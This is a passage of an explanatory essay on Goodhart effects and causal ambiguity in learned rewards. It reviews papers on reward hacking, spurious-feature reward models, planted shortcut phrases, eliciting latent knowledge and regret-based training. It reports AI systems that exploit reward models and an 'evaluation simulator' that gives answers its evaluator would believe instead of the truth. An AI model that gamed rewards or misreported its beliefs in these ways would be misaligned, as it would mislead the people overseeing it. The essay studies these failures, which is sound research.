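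When a system manipulates a proxy directly, its input may not be unusual. Ashton classifies the dog's barometer button as metric manipulation. If air pressure is random, the barometer reads "high" half the time anyway, so the reading after the dog presses the button would not look unusual in a check.

The check could also look at the dog's last action, but a button press would be unusual only if the dog rarely pressed the button during training. If the dog pressed it often, the training data would contain many records of a press followed by a high reading. Because the check measures how rare a situation is, it can miss misleading situations that are common.

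Measuring the goal would expose the manipulation. If the study app's phone lock teaches nothing, a student of average knowledge whose phone is locked will be about 2.7 standard deviations below the knowledge that the records predict for that much app time. But the school can discover this only by locking the phone and then testing the student.

### Progress reports that track the proxy

Many systems report progress on the proxy because the goal is slower or more expensive to measure. These reports can't reveal a causal Goodhart effect. If the school locks students' phones, recorded app time will rise whether or not the app teaches them. Both causal hypotheses predict this rise equally well, so even after a hundred such reports, a Bayesian learner has no reason to change the weight it gives each one. A learner that counts each rise as a success would do worse by becoming more confident in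 the proxy.

The same pattern appears in reward models. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the failing robot averaged 277 on the learned reward, while a robot trained on the true reward averaged 124. On the true reward, they scored −27 and 129, respectively. Someone who watched only the learned reward would have thought the failing robot was more than twice as good.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked predicted reward and actual accuracy as language models trained on math problems. The two diverged sharply with InfoRM, a reward model designed to filter out irrelevant information. The language model's average accuracy on two sets of problems fell from 66.9% before this training to 48.0% after it, while a language model trained with a standard reward model finished at 67.8%. In tests of the reward models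 themselves, InfoRM picked the better of two solutions 66.1% of the time and the standard model 67.9%, a difference too small to predict such a drop from. Yang's team ran InfoRM as a baseline for their own method, so its developers might have got better results from it.

A separate evaluator helps only if it doesn't share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their language models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They then used a different language model that had not been trained on that data, and found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

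Delay also makes the problem harder to notice. If the school tests knowledge only at the end of the year, weekly reports of rising app time will look good for months. By the time the exam results arrive, the school may have extended the lock to every student.

### Variables missing from the input

In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, leaving it only the spoon's position. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. It brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that used the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The failures therefore came from the reward model, which couldn't learn the goal without information about the food.

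Training more reward models on the same input wouldn't have produced a useful flag. None of them could represent "the food reaches the mouth", so the true goal was missing from every possible list of candidates and realizability failed. Every such model gives the same score to two plans that move the spoon identically, even if only one spills the food. Collecting more preferences wouldn't fix this, though a person watching the robot would notice the spill at once.

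A variable can also be missing in practice even when the input contains everything needed to compute it. In the itch-scratching task, a successful scratch depended on where the robot touched the arm, how far that was from the previous contact, and how much force it used. The reward model received all of this information but didn't learn to combine it, even with more data or a larger network. Adding one variable that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance.

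### Forcing hypotheses to differ

If independently trained networks tend to learn the same shortcut, a designer can train them to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed a method for this called DivDis. Suppose a classifier learns from labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can fit the labels perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. DivDis also uses unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will work, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass.

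It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, and minimizes

prediction error + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × label imbalance.

The first term trains every head to fit the labelled photographs. The second measures how well one head's outputs on the unlabelled photographs can be predicted from another's. The third penalises solutions in which a head gives nearly every unlabelled photograph the same label. The designer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to weight the last two terms.

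Mutual information is better than a count of disagreements because a head and its opposite disagree on every photograph while using the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled set contains 25 photographs of each combination of animal and background. An animal head and a background head agree on half of them, and one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is 0. Two identical heads have a mutual information of 1 bit, and so do two opposite heads. DivDis therefore favours the pair that uses different features.

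Next, DivDis finds the photographs on which the heads differ most, has a person label a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In some cases a single label was enough. On a standard test with birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, DivDis raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by more than 15%. In tests where the shortcut fitted every training label, it did better with four new labels than two other methods did with 128. DivDis is close to what ambiguity detection needs, because it produces rival hypotheses that nobody wrote down and has a person label cases where they conflict.

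Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, that these results depend heavily on the unlabelled data. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which pushes each new hypothesis to disagree with earlier ones, and varied r, the share of unlabelled cases in which the shortcut gives the correct answer.

- At r = 0.5, as in the set of 100 photographs, DivDis works best. D-BAT pushes its second hypothesis towards the exact opposite of the first.
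- At r = 0, every unlabelled cow is on sand and every camel is on grass. The animal and background rules always disagree, so D-BAT works best. The two rules now have a mutual information of 1 bit, so DivDis penalizes the pair it should find.
- As r approaches 1, the unlabelled data stop separating the two rules, and both methods fall to the accuracy of guessing.

Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled data moved away from each method's best value of r. To choose the right method, a designer would need to know roughly how often the shortcut fails, but someone who hasn't noticed the shortcut can't know that.

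The results also depended on the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rules it tends to learn first. Replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points. By choosing the unlabelled data, Benoit and colleagues could make one type of network learn the right rule while another did no better than guessing, or the reverse. Training more than two hypotheses did not meaningfully improve the results, even though the researchers assumed that someone would always pick the best one. The dependence on inductive bias fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that, after receiving the same rewards, some models solved the math problems and others chose A.

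For causal Goodhart effects, the unlabelled data are an even bigger obstacle. Suppose the school's records include motivation, and motivation has always matched app time exactly (the r = 1 case). One head could predict knowledge from app time and another from motivation, and the two would agree on every record, labelled or not. The heads would disagree about students with locked phones, but there are no such students before the phones are locked. A designer could simulate them, but the simulation would need the causal knowledge that the detector lacks.

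### Reward models with causal assumptions

The missing cases are easier to create for text, because another language model can rewrite an answer and change one feature at a time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses such rewrites in a method called CROME. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, in effect intervening on that attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

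CROME also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Because neither answer is relevant to the question, the reward model learns not to favour the longer or more polished one, and nobody has to list the spurious attributes in advance.

On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, a version built on Google's Gemma-2-9B averaged 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier data-augmentation method. Its score on safety questions rose from 74.7% to 87.1%, and it did better on 21 of 23 tests that altered the inputs without changing their meaning. But with a Qwen model, accuracy on the hardest chat questions fell from 64.8% to 61.7%.

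CROME still needs a person or a model to decide which attributes cause quality. It assumes that true quality depends only on those attributes and the question, and that this relationship stays the same when other people write or judge the answers. If the language model wrongly lists "detailed" as a cause of quality, CROME will generate many examples that teach the reward model to favour detail. If the list omits an important attribute, CROME won't generate rewrites specifically for it, though the reward model may still learn something about it from the original preferences.

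Yang and colleagues' own method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts, without using a list of attributes. It calculates the reward from only one part, which they call causal. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever information makes the estimates accurate. A further step makes the two parts together retain the original description, so that the method can't discard information.

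On math problems unlike its training data, CausalRM picked the better of two solutions 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the next best reward model. The language models trained with it averaged 89.6% on these problems, against 88.5% for the next best.

The team also planted a spurious correlation in dialogue data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase did not predict which answer was preferred. A standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, while CausalRM lost 1.7.

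In this test, some pairs still gave CausalRM useful evidence. If the team added the phrase to each answer independently, only the preferred answer had it in 64% of pairs and only the rejected answer in 4%. In the remaining 32%, both or neither had it, so the phrase couldn't explain the preference. Perfect confounding removes these informative pairs. CausalRM identifies the "causal" part by how well it predicts preferences. In the multiple-choice experiment, "the answer is A" would have predicted every reward, so nothing in the method would have marked that feature as spurious.

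Both methods make a reward model less likely to learn a shortcut, but neither flags cases where the cause of quality remains uncertain. A designer could build several versions of CROME with different lists of causal attributes and flag answers on which their scores conflict. These lists would also make the causal assumptions explicit and so easier for a person to challenge.

### Checking that each gain carries over

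A system can also test the link between proxy and goal as it acts. A 2026 talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argues for checking whether each improvement in a surrogate, or proxy, still brings a matching improvement in its target, rather than whether the two are correlated. The talk uses as its model the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. Optimizing a surrogate similarly relies on feedback to keep the surrogate and target in step, and it stops being useful when their gains no longer match.

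This check works well when the link weakens gradually and the goal is quick to measure. In the windmill example from the previous section, each new windmill reduces the output of every other windmill in the valley by one unit. The first windmill adds 100 units a year, the second adds 98 and the fourteenth adds 74. Forty windmills need to average 75 units each to pay for themselves. A builder who measures the total output after each addition would see the gains shrink and could stop after the thirteenth windmill, even without understanding why they shrink.

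The school could run the same check on the study app by raising app time by 0.5 for a random group of students and comparing their knowledge with that of a similar group. If the app teaches, knowledge should rise by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and if it doesn't, the expected difference is 0. With 200 students in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.1, so the school could tell these outcomes apart fairly reliably. The check doesn't require a list of rival goals, and it would expose a shortcut that every network in an ensemble had learned.

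Noticing this reliance requires measuring the goal, which people often use a proxy to avoid. Margueritte, Balcıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note that researchers use short-term surrogates when observing the real outcome in enough people is too expensive or impractical. There are many causal definitions of a good surrogate, but most can't be verified from the available data. If a school replaces its final exam with a quick quiz, it still has to find out whether raising quiz scores raises knowledge.

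The check comes too late when an action does its damage before anyone can measure the goal. If the school raises app time every week but learns each increase's effect on knowledge only 20 weeks later, it will have made 20 increases before it can judge the first. A smaller first step limits the harm only if harm grows with the size of the step. When the first step can't be undone, or when small steps work and a larger one suddenly fails, the gains match until the damage has happened. In those cases, only a forecast made before the action can warn of the damage.

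## After a flag, what can a person's answer settle and what takes an experiment?

When the study app system flags its plan to lock students' phones, the flag may reflect uncertainty about what the school wants or about what the lock will do. The head teacher can say at once whether the school wants students to use the app more or to know more. But if nobody has ever locked the phones, any opinion the head teacher has about whether the lock will make students learn more could easily be wrong.

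It makes sense to ask what the head teacher wants first, because the answer can make the question about effects unnecessary. If the head teacher only wants more app use, perhaps to justify the cost of the licence, the lock achieves that whether or not the app teaches anything. If the head teacher wants knowledge, the system can rule out app use as the goal, but the three causal structures that fit its records still predict a gain of either 1.6 or 0, and further questions about what the school wants won't show which is correct.

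### Asking about neglected features

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) is a robot system that looks for useful questions to ask about what a person wants. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a table by guiding it through the motion. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to attend to it.

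Their model gives each feature of a movement, such as its distance from the laptop, a value φᵢ. The person assigns the feature an importance θᵢ and pays it an amount of attention βᵢ. The probability of a demonstration τ is then proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)).

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects what the person does. If the person pays no attention to the laptop, the product is 0 whether the laptop's importance is 0 or 5, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but overlooks it.

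ASQ looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. How much variation is normal depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible subset of the features. This gave them the typical variance of each feature when demonstrators attend to it and when they don't. ASQ compares the real demonstrations with these figures and picks the set of neglected features that best explains the demonstrations. With four features, there are 16 possible sets.

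The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle a feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from the combined data, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the laptop and on the original ones for everything else.

In simulation, the arm had to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more about whatever the system asked. ASQ recovered the true reward better than systems that asked about random features, and came close to a version that knew which features the demonstrator had ignored. When the demonstrator ignored height above the table, the learned reward was already good before any question, because movements that did well on the other three features tended to stay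 low. So an ambiguity in the data doesn't always affect what the system should do.

Merker and colleagues also tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations after a generic request, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 after a generic request and by 0.016 after the robot showed its plan.

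Most of that benefit came from how ASQ weights the demonstrations. Without the weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. With the weighting for all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Still, the weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was attending to, and naming a feature gives it reason to think the person was attending to that feature.

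The study didn't test whether ASQ finds the right question for real people, because the researchers always had the robot name the correct feature. They also told the participants in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody had a chance to say that they didn't care about one.

The answers were sometimes ambiguous too. Some participants thought "distance to the laptop" meant they should demonstrate a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer than before. Others thought it meant staying as far away as possible. A question about what someone wants has to make the options clear, and Merker and colleagues suggest using pictures of the intended behaviour to do this.

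ASQ also needs someone to supply a list of features. A language model can remove irrelevant ones, such as distance to a fork, which helps with Soares's worry about endless questions over wind patterns. But the researchers instructed the language model to exclude a feature whenever its relevance was unclear. The robot will never ask about an important feature that the language model wrongly excluded or that nobody put on the list.

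A more basic weakness of ASQ's variance test is that it can miss causal Goodhart effects. It is designed to find features that a person neglected, and a proxy that always moves with the goal doesn't look neglected. Suppose every student whom the trainers labelled good had both high app time and high knowledge, with little variation in either. ASQ would treat both as features the trainers had attended to, so it wouldn't query which one mattered.

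### Preferences with reasons

Asking people why they prefer something is one way to separate two features that always occur together. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called ReCouPLe in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They hope to reduce causal Goodhart effects, among other problems. In their example, a person always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The preferences fit both "large" and "red", but the person can add "because it is larger".

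ReCouPLe represents the robot's movements as vectors and uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the same space. It splits each vector into a part along that direction and a remainder, then trains the reward model to predict the preference from the first part.

In a simulated task, the larger of two cubes was always red during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. A reward model trained on this task alone ranked 54% of new pairs correctly. Adding a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised this to 60%, and also adding reasons for the preferences raised it to 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the preferences, the model reached 78%. Reasons didn't help in every case. In one of four tasks, the version with reasons that did best overall scored 86%, compared with 91% for a model without reasons. The researchers generated all the reasons automatically,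 and people may give vaguer or less accurate ones.

A reason can also contain a claim about effects. If a head teacher says "I prefer this plan because students will use the app more, and that helps them learn", the first half describes the plan and the second half is a causal hypothesis. The head teacher can settle whether learning is the goal, but it takes an experiment to find out whether using the app more helps students learn. For years, a doctor might have said that a drug was good because it raised HDL cholesterol, but in trials several drugs that raised HDL failed to prevent heart attacks.

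### Answers that nobody can check

If the AI system knows more about effects than the people around it, they could try asking it. For this to work, they would have to train it to report what it believes even when they can't check the answer. This is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where a latent variable is one the people asking can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far feedback alone can solve it.

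The proof uses goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the goal that the developers reward and Ũ some other goal. Let S be the set of situations available for training, where each situation is a probability distribution over what the system may encounter. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, in every situation in S, the same policies are optimal for both goals. This ambiguity is harmless if the two goals also agree everywhere outside S, but it matters if there is a situation outside S where every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.

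Suppose the training method might produce any system that behaves optimally in S. One such system pursues Ũ everywhere. Its behaviour in S is also optimal for U, so the training method doesn't rule it out, but it does very badly outside S. The method may therefore produce a system with the wrong goal.

Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty by comparing a system that gives its own best guess about the truth with an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer its evaluator would believe. In one of their examples, a model is trained with feedback from a human engineer to say whether computer programs are correct. Suppose the model can recognise every bug, but the engineer misses subtle ones.

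| Program | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer | Answer the engineer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Subtle bug | incorrect | correct | correct |

If the developers train only on the first two kinds of program, all the feedback is correct, but the honest model and the simulator earn the same rewards. If they add programs with subtle bugs, the feedback distinguishes the two models but favours the simulator. The engineer's feedback can't favour the honest model, because the two models differ only where the engineer is wrong.

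The main theorem covers the case where all the feedback is correct. It assumes that

- the developers reward answers that match the evaluator's best guess
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere
- as far as the developers know, the training method could produce any system that is optimal in the training situations.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A companion theorem covers feedback with predictable mistakes, as in the last row of the table. With such feedback and some further conditions on the task, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

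The main theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, not how likely this is. A particular training method might favour honest systems for some other reason, such as honesty being simpler to learn, in which case the third assumption would fail. Developers could also use evidence other than behaviour, such as the system's internal workings. The theorem covers questions about the values of variables, such as "How much will these students know after a year of locked phones?", but not questions about which variables cause which, such as "Does app use cause knowledge?"

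A detector that includes both "give the true answer" and "give the answer the engineer would believe" among the possible goals would correctly flag a program with a subtle bug. But if it then asked the engineer for a label, the engineer would miss the bug and say "correct", and the detector would permanently remove the true goal. The engineer could do better by answering in words, "I want the truth, even when I would get it wrong". That settles what the engineer wants, but the system still has to understand the sentence as intended, and labels can't confirm that it has.

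Better measurements can move a question out of this category. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which was a latent variable while astronomers could only infer its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable in 1846, when Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted region and saw it about one degree from its calculated position. Similarly, a school that can't judge whether the system's forecast about the lock is honest can lock some phones and test the students.

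### Testing causal hypotheses by acting

Imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert, gives an example of how to choose such tests. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the brake light indicator is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's behaviour very well, because the indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. But when the network drives, the indicator stays off until the network brakes, so the network may not brake for a pedestrian.

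A network drives better without the dashboard in its input, even though it has less information. Similarly, in an earlier video-game driving experiment, a network that received the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one that didn't, but it had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38).

Statistical tests on the recordings may not reveal the mistake. In a simple task called MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues gave the learner two variables that influenced the expert's action and one that only recorded the previous action. All three were strongly related to the expert's next action. Those relationships almost disappeared once the previous time step was accounted for, so a standard test would have ruled out all three as causes. The test failed because the previous state and action almost completely determined the current state, which violates one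 of the test's assumptions.

The method in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* starts by listing the causal hypotheses. Each variable either influences the expert's action or doesn't, so n variables give 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. The method trains a single network that takes a graph as an extra input and ignores every variable the graph marks as irrelevant. The network can therefore act on any of the hypotheses, including "the driver responds to pedestrians" and "the driver responds to the brake light".

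The system then chooses between the graphs using one of two kinds of intervention. In the first, it finds the situations where the graphs' policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and favours the graphs that best predict the answers. In the second, it picks a graph, follows that graph's policy for a whole episode, and records the total reward. Over many episodes, it increasingly favours graphs that lead to higher rewards.

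Trying every graph would often be impossible. For the Atari game Pong, the researchers compressed each image into 30 variables, which gives more than a billion graphs. They assumed each variable raises or lowers a graph's score by a fixed amount, so the system has to estimate only 30 weights. This works only if the variables are reasonably separate. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables together, the reward after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165.

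Asking the expert and acting in the environment each identified the correct graph in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot task. Acting took tens of episodes, while another imitation method needed about 1,500 to do as well on Hopper. Asking took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly queries the expert, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper.

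Asking the expert didn't help on the three Atari games. Acting in the games did, and in two of them it brought performance up to the level of a system that had never seen the misleading variable. De Haan and colleagues think asking failed because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. A policy could match the expert in most situations and still lose the game because of the few where it doesn't.

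These graphs describe what causes the expert's actions, not whether a proxy causes a goal, which is why asking the expert could work. A driver can answer "Would you brake here if the indicator were off?" because this causal question is about the driver's own behavior. The driver has no such special knowledge of whether locking phones helps students learn. Only the approach based on acting can be used for that question, and it requires measuring the goal after each attempt. It also requires trying hypotheses that may be wrong, which is fine in a video game but not when a wrong one could make a car ignore pedestrians.

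Later methods avoid some of these trials by using other information. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they perform a task and uses this to guide the learner towards the relevant parts of the image. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses causal structure to exclude misleading inputs. In one of its tests, wind disturbs the compass of a simulated ant in a maze. Learners that use the compass steer into walls when the wind changes, while causal methods learn to navigate without the compass.

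### Searching for situations that separate the goals

The system also has to find a situation where its hypotheses disagree, and such situations may be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

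Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes. If the reward for success is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the mouse will usually fail.

The alternative is to train against an adversary that picks mazes where the mouse has high regret, meaning that it earns far less than the best possible reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps picking those mazes, without needing any information about the proxy, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, the policy will be within ε of optimal for any mixture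 of mazes from the same space.

In experiments, ordinary training learned the right goal only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of mazes. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower rates. These methods failed when the adversary had too few separating mazes to choose from. An adversary that could create such mazes by editing others succeeded even when the original training set had none.

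Estimating regret was harder in a more complex task with keys and chests. The adversary doesn't normally know the best possible reward, so it used the highest reward the mouse had achieved in each maze. In mazes with few chests, the mouse rarely did well by chance, so these estimates were unreliable. As a result, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the separating situations. If it comes from an evaluator who makes mistakes there, like the engineer with subtle bugs, the adversary could concentrate training on those mistakes. The guarantee also covers only situations that the developers can create in training. If a simulator is built on the assumption that using the app teaches students, it contains no school in which the phone lock fails, so an adversary searching that simulator can't find one. Someone has to test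 the assumption on real students to find out whether it is true.

### What a test is worth

A test takes time and effort, so the system should first check whether the result could be worth it. Suppose it assigns equal probability to app use causing knowledge and to the lock having no effect on knowledge. As before, the lock costs 0.5 per student and raises knowledge by 1.6 if app use causes knowledge.

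If the system locks the phones at once, the expected benefit per student is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a perfect test, it would lock them only if app use teaches, so the expected benefit would be 0.5 × (1.6 − 0.5) = 0.55. The test can add up to 0.25 per student because it avoids the loss of 0.5 in the half of cases where the lock would achieve nothing.

Statisticians call this figure the expected value of perfect information. It is an upper limit on what any new information can be worth, and a real test is worthwhile only if its own expected value exceeds its cost (*Value of Information*, 2017). The limit depends on how uncertain the system is and how closely matched the options are.

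| Probability that app use teaches | Best choice without a test | Expected benefit without a test | Expected benefit with a perfect test | Maximum value of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | don't lock | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1/3 | lock | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | lock | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | lock | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

In the row for 1/3, the three causal structures have equal weight, and testing is worth much more than acting without a test. At 0.9, the test might not be worth running.

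The same calculation applies to a person's opinion about effects. Suppose the head teacher predicts correctly 80% of the time, both when the lock will work and when it won't. If the system starts from equal probabilities and follows this advice, its expected benefit is 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.6 − 0.5) = 0.39. Asking is therefore worth 0.09, about a third of the value of a perfect test. Asking takes almost no effort, so it is still a good place to start.

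An experiment can come much closer to a perfect test. For example, the school could lock the phones of nine randomly chosen students, raise their app time to P = 2, and later measure their knowledge.

- If app use teaches, each student's knowledge has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The average of nine students has a standard deviation of 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2.
- If the lock has no effect, each student's knowledge has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of nine has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

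The school concludes that the lock works if the average is above 0.8. If app use teaches, this cut-off is 4 standard deviations below the expected average, so the chance of wrongly rejecting the lock is about 0.003%. If the lock has no effect, the cut-off is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected average, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is about 0.8%.

With these error rates, the expected benefit for each remaining student is about 0.548, almost as good as with a perfect test. In a school of 1,000 students, the trial increases the total expected benefit by about 0.248 × 991, or 246, compared with locking every phone at once, minus whatever the school loses by measuring and waiting. Even a single trial with the same cut-off would add about 0.15 per remaining student, more than half the maximum.

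A gentler trial is safer but needs more students. If the lock raised app time by only 0.5, the expected gain in knowledge would be a quarter as large, and the school would need 16 times as many students, or 144, for the same error rates.

### Actions that can't be undone

The calculation so far assumes that a failed lock does only 0.5 of harm. Suppose instead that a lock that doesn't teach does lasting harm of 3 per student. Locking the phones at once then has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.95, so without a test the system should do nothing. A perfect test is worth more than before, 0.55 instead of 0.25, but each trial does an expected net harm of 0.95. By this arithmetic, the expected benefit of the nine trials exceeds their expected harm in any school of 25 or more students. But the trials may leave those nine students permanently worse off for the sake of the others, and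 a school could reasonably refuse to run them.

Some actions are too risky to try even once. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell from experience which is which, and it can't undo the choice after trying one. Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee a good outcome.

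Their solution lets the agent ask a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. The agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the agent's performance can approach the mentor's while its rate of asking falls towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards.

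These guarantees compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor knows which action is safe, the agent can learn this without trying the other one. But if the mentor also believes that using the app makes students learn, they will demonstrate locking the phones, and an agent that copies them has zero regret even though no student learns anything. The demonstration shows what the mentor would do, but it prevents a causal Goodhart effect only if the mentor understands the causal link.

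When neither asking a person nor trying the action is good enough, the system can only look for other evidence about the same causal link, such as a natural experiment based on the random inheritance of genes that affect HDL. If no such evidence exists, the system can't resolve the ambiguity and has to decide whether to do without the action.

### Small trials and large actions

A trial can also be harmless and precise but give the wrong answer about the full plan. Suppose the windmill builder tests one windmill in each of nine valleys, and every windmill produces 100 units of energy a year. The results agree perfectly, but the builder can't tell from them whether windmills in the same valley reduce each other's output.

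Repeating the trial in more valleys wouldn't help. A windmill standing alone produces 100 units either way, so the result can't change the builder's decision.

The same could happen with the phone lock. Nine students with locked phones might use the app properly, but if a school locked every phone, someone might discover how to leave the app running unattended and tell everyone else. App time would still rise to P = 2, but knowledge would no longer rise with it. The 0.8% error rate doesn't include this risk because it covers only chance variation among students under the trial's conditions.

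A better trial recreates the part of the full plan for which the hypotheses predict different results. The school could lock every phone in one class instead of nine phones across the school. The builder could put ten windmills in one valley. Their total output would be 1,000 units if they don't affect each other, and 10 × (100 − 9) = 910 units if each one lowers the output of every other by one unit. To choose this trial, the builder must already suspect that windmills slow the wind for one another.

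## Does acting on a mixture of hypotheses protect without any question being asked?

Asking and testing both take time, and sometimes neither is possible. A system could instead keep all its goal hypotheses, weight each by its probability, and choose the plan with the highest weighted average score. Great harm under one hypothesis would lower a plan's average, so the system might avoid Goodhart effects without flagging any ambiguity. Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski disagreed about this in forum posts in 2019, and David Manheim added a narrower argument about causal Goodhart effects.

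### Armstrong's case for averaging

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, describes a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point per turn and 100 points for running over a baby. Given only these penalties, it steers around the baby and crushes some vases, which people also value. Armstrong would tell the robot that the baby is one example of something valuable, and that people value about one in six of the other kinds of object, at 10 points each. The robot then picks a nine-turn route that crushes two objects, with an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. If it learns from people's corrections that they value one object in three, it switches to a route that crushes only one, without asking about any particular object.

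This works because the robot's uncertainty is lopsided. An unknown object may be worth keeping, but nobody wants it crushed. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong shows that symmetric uncertainty gives no such protection. If the goal equals the proxy plus an unknown error, and every error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in the average and the agent maximises the proxy as if it had no doubts. To avoid this, it needs some knowledge about which way the proxy is likely to be wrong.

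Even with that knowledge, averaging can ignore a goal completely. *When Goodharting is optimal*, another of Armstrong's posts, has a robot that may earn its reward on a left-hand square or a right-hand one. If the left is slightly more probable, the robot goes there and stays forever. Armstrong argues that this is reasonable, because walking back and forth wastes turns and either goal could have turned out to be the more probable one. He thinks such behaviour worries people because they know things about their real goals that the example leaves out. He concludes that we shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

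- The system averages over the goals instead of following only the most probable one.
- The right goal is among them, without an unfairly low probability.
- The goals' scores are on a common scale.
- If the real goal has diminishing returns, the system takes this into account.

If returns diminish even mildly, the robot keeps going back to both squares. Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to meet, since learners are often biased towards simple goals and the right goal may be complicated.

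### Demski's reply

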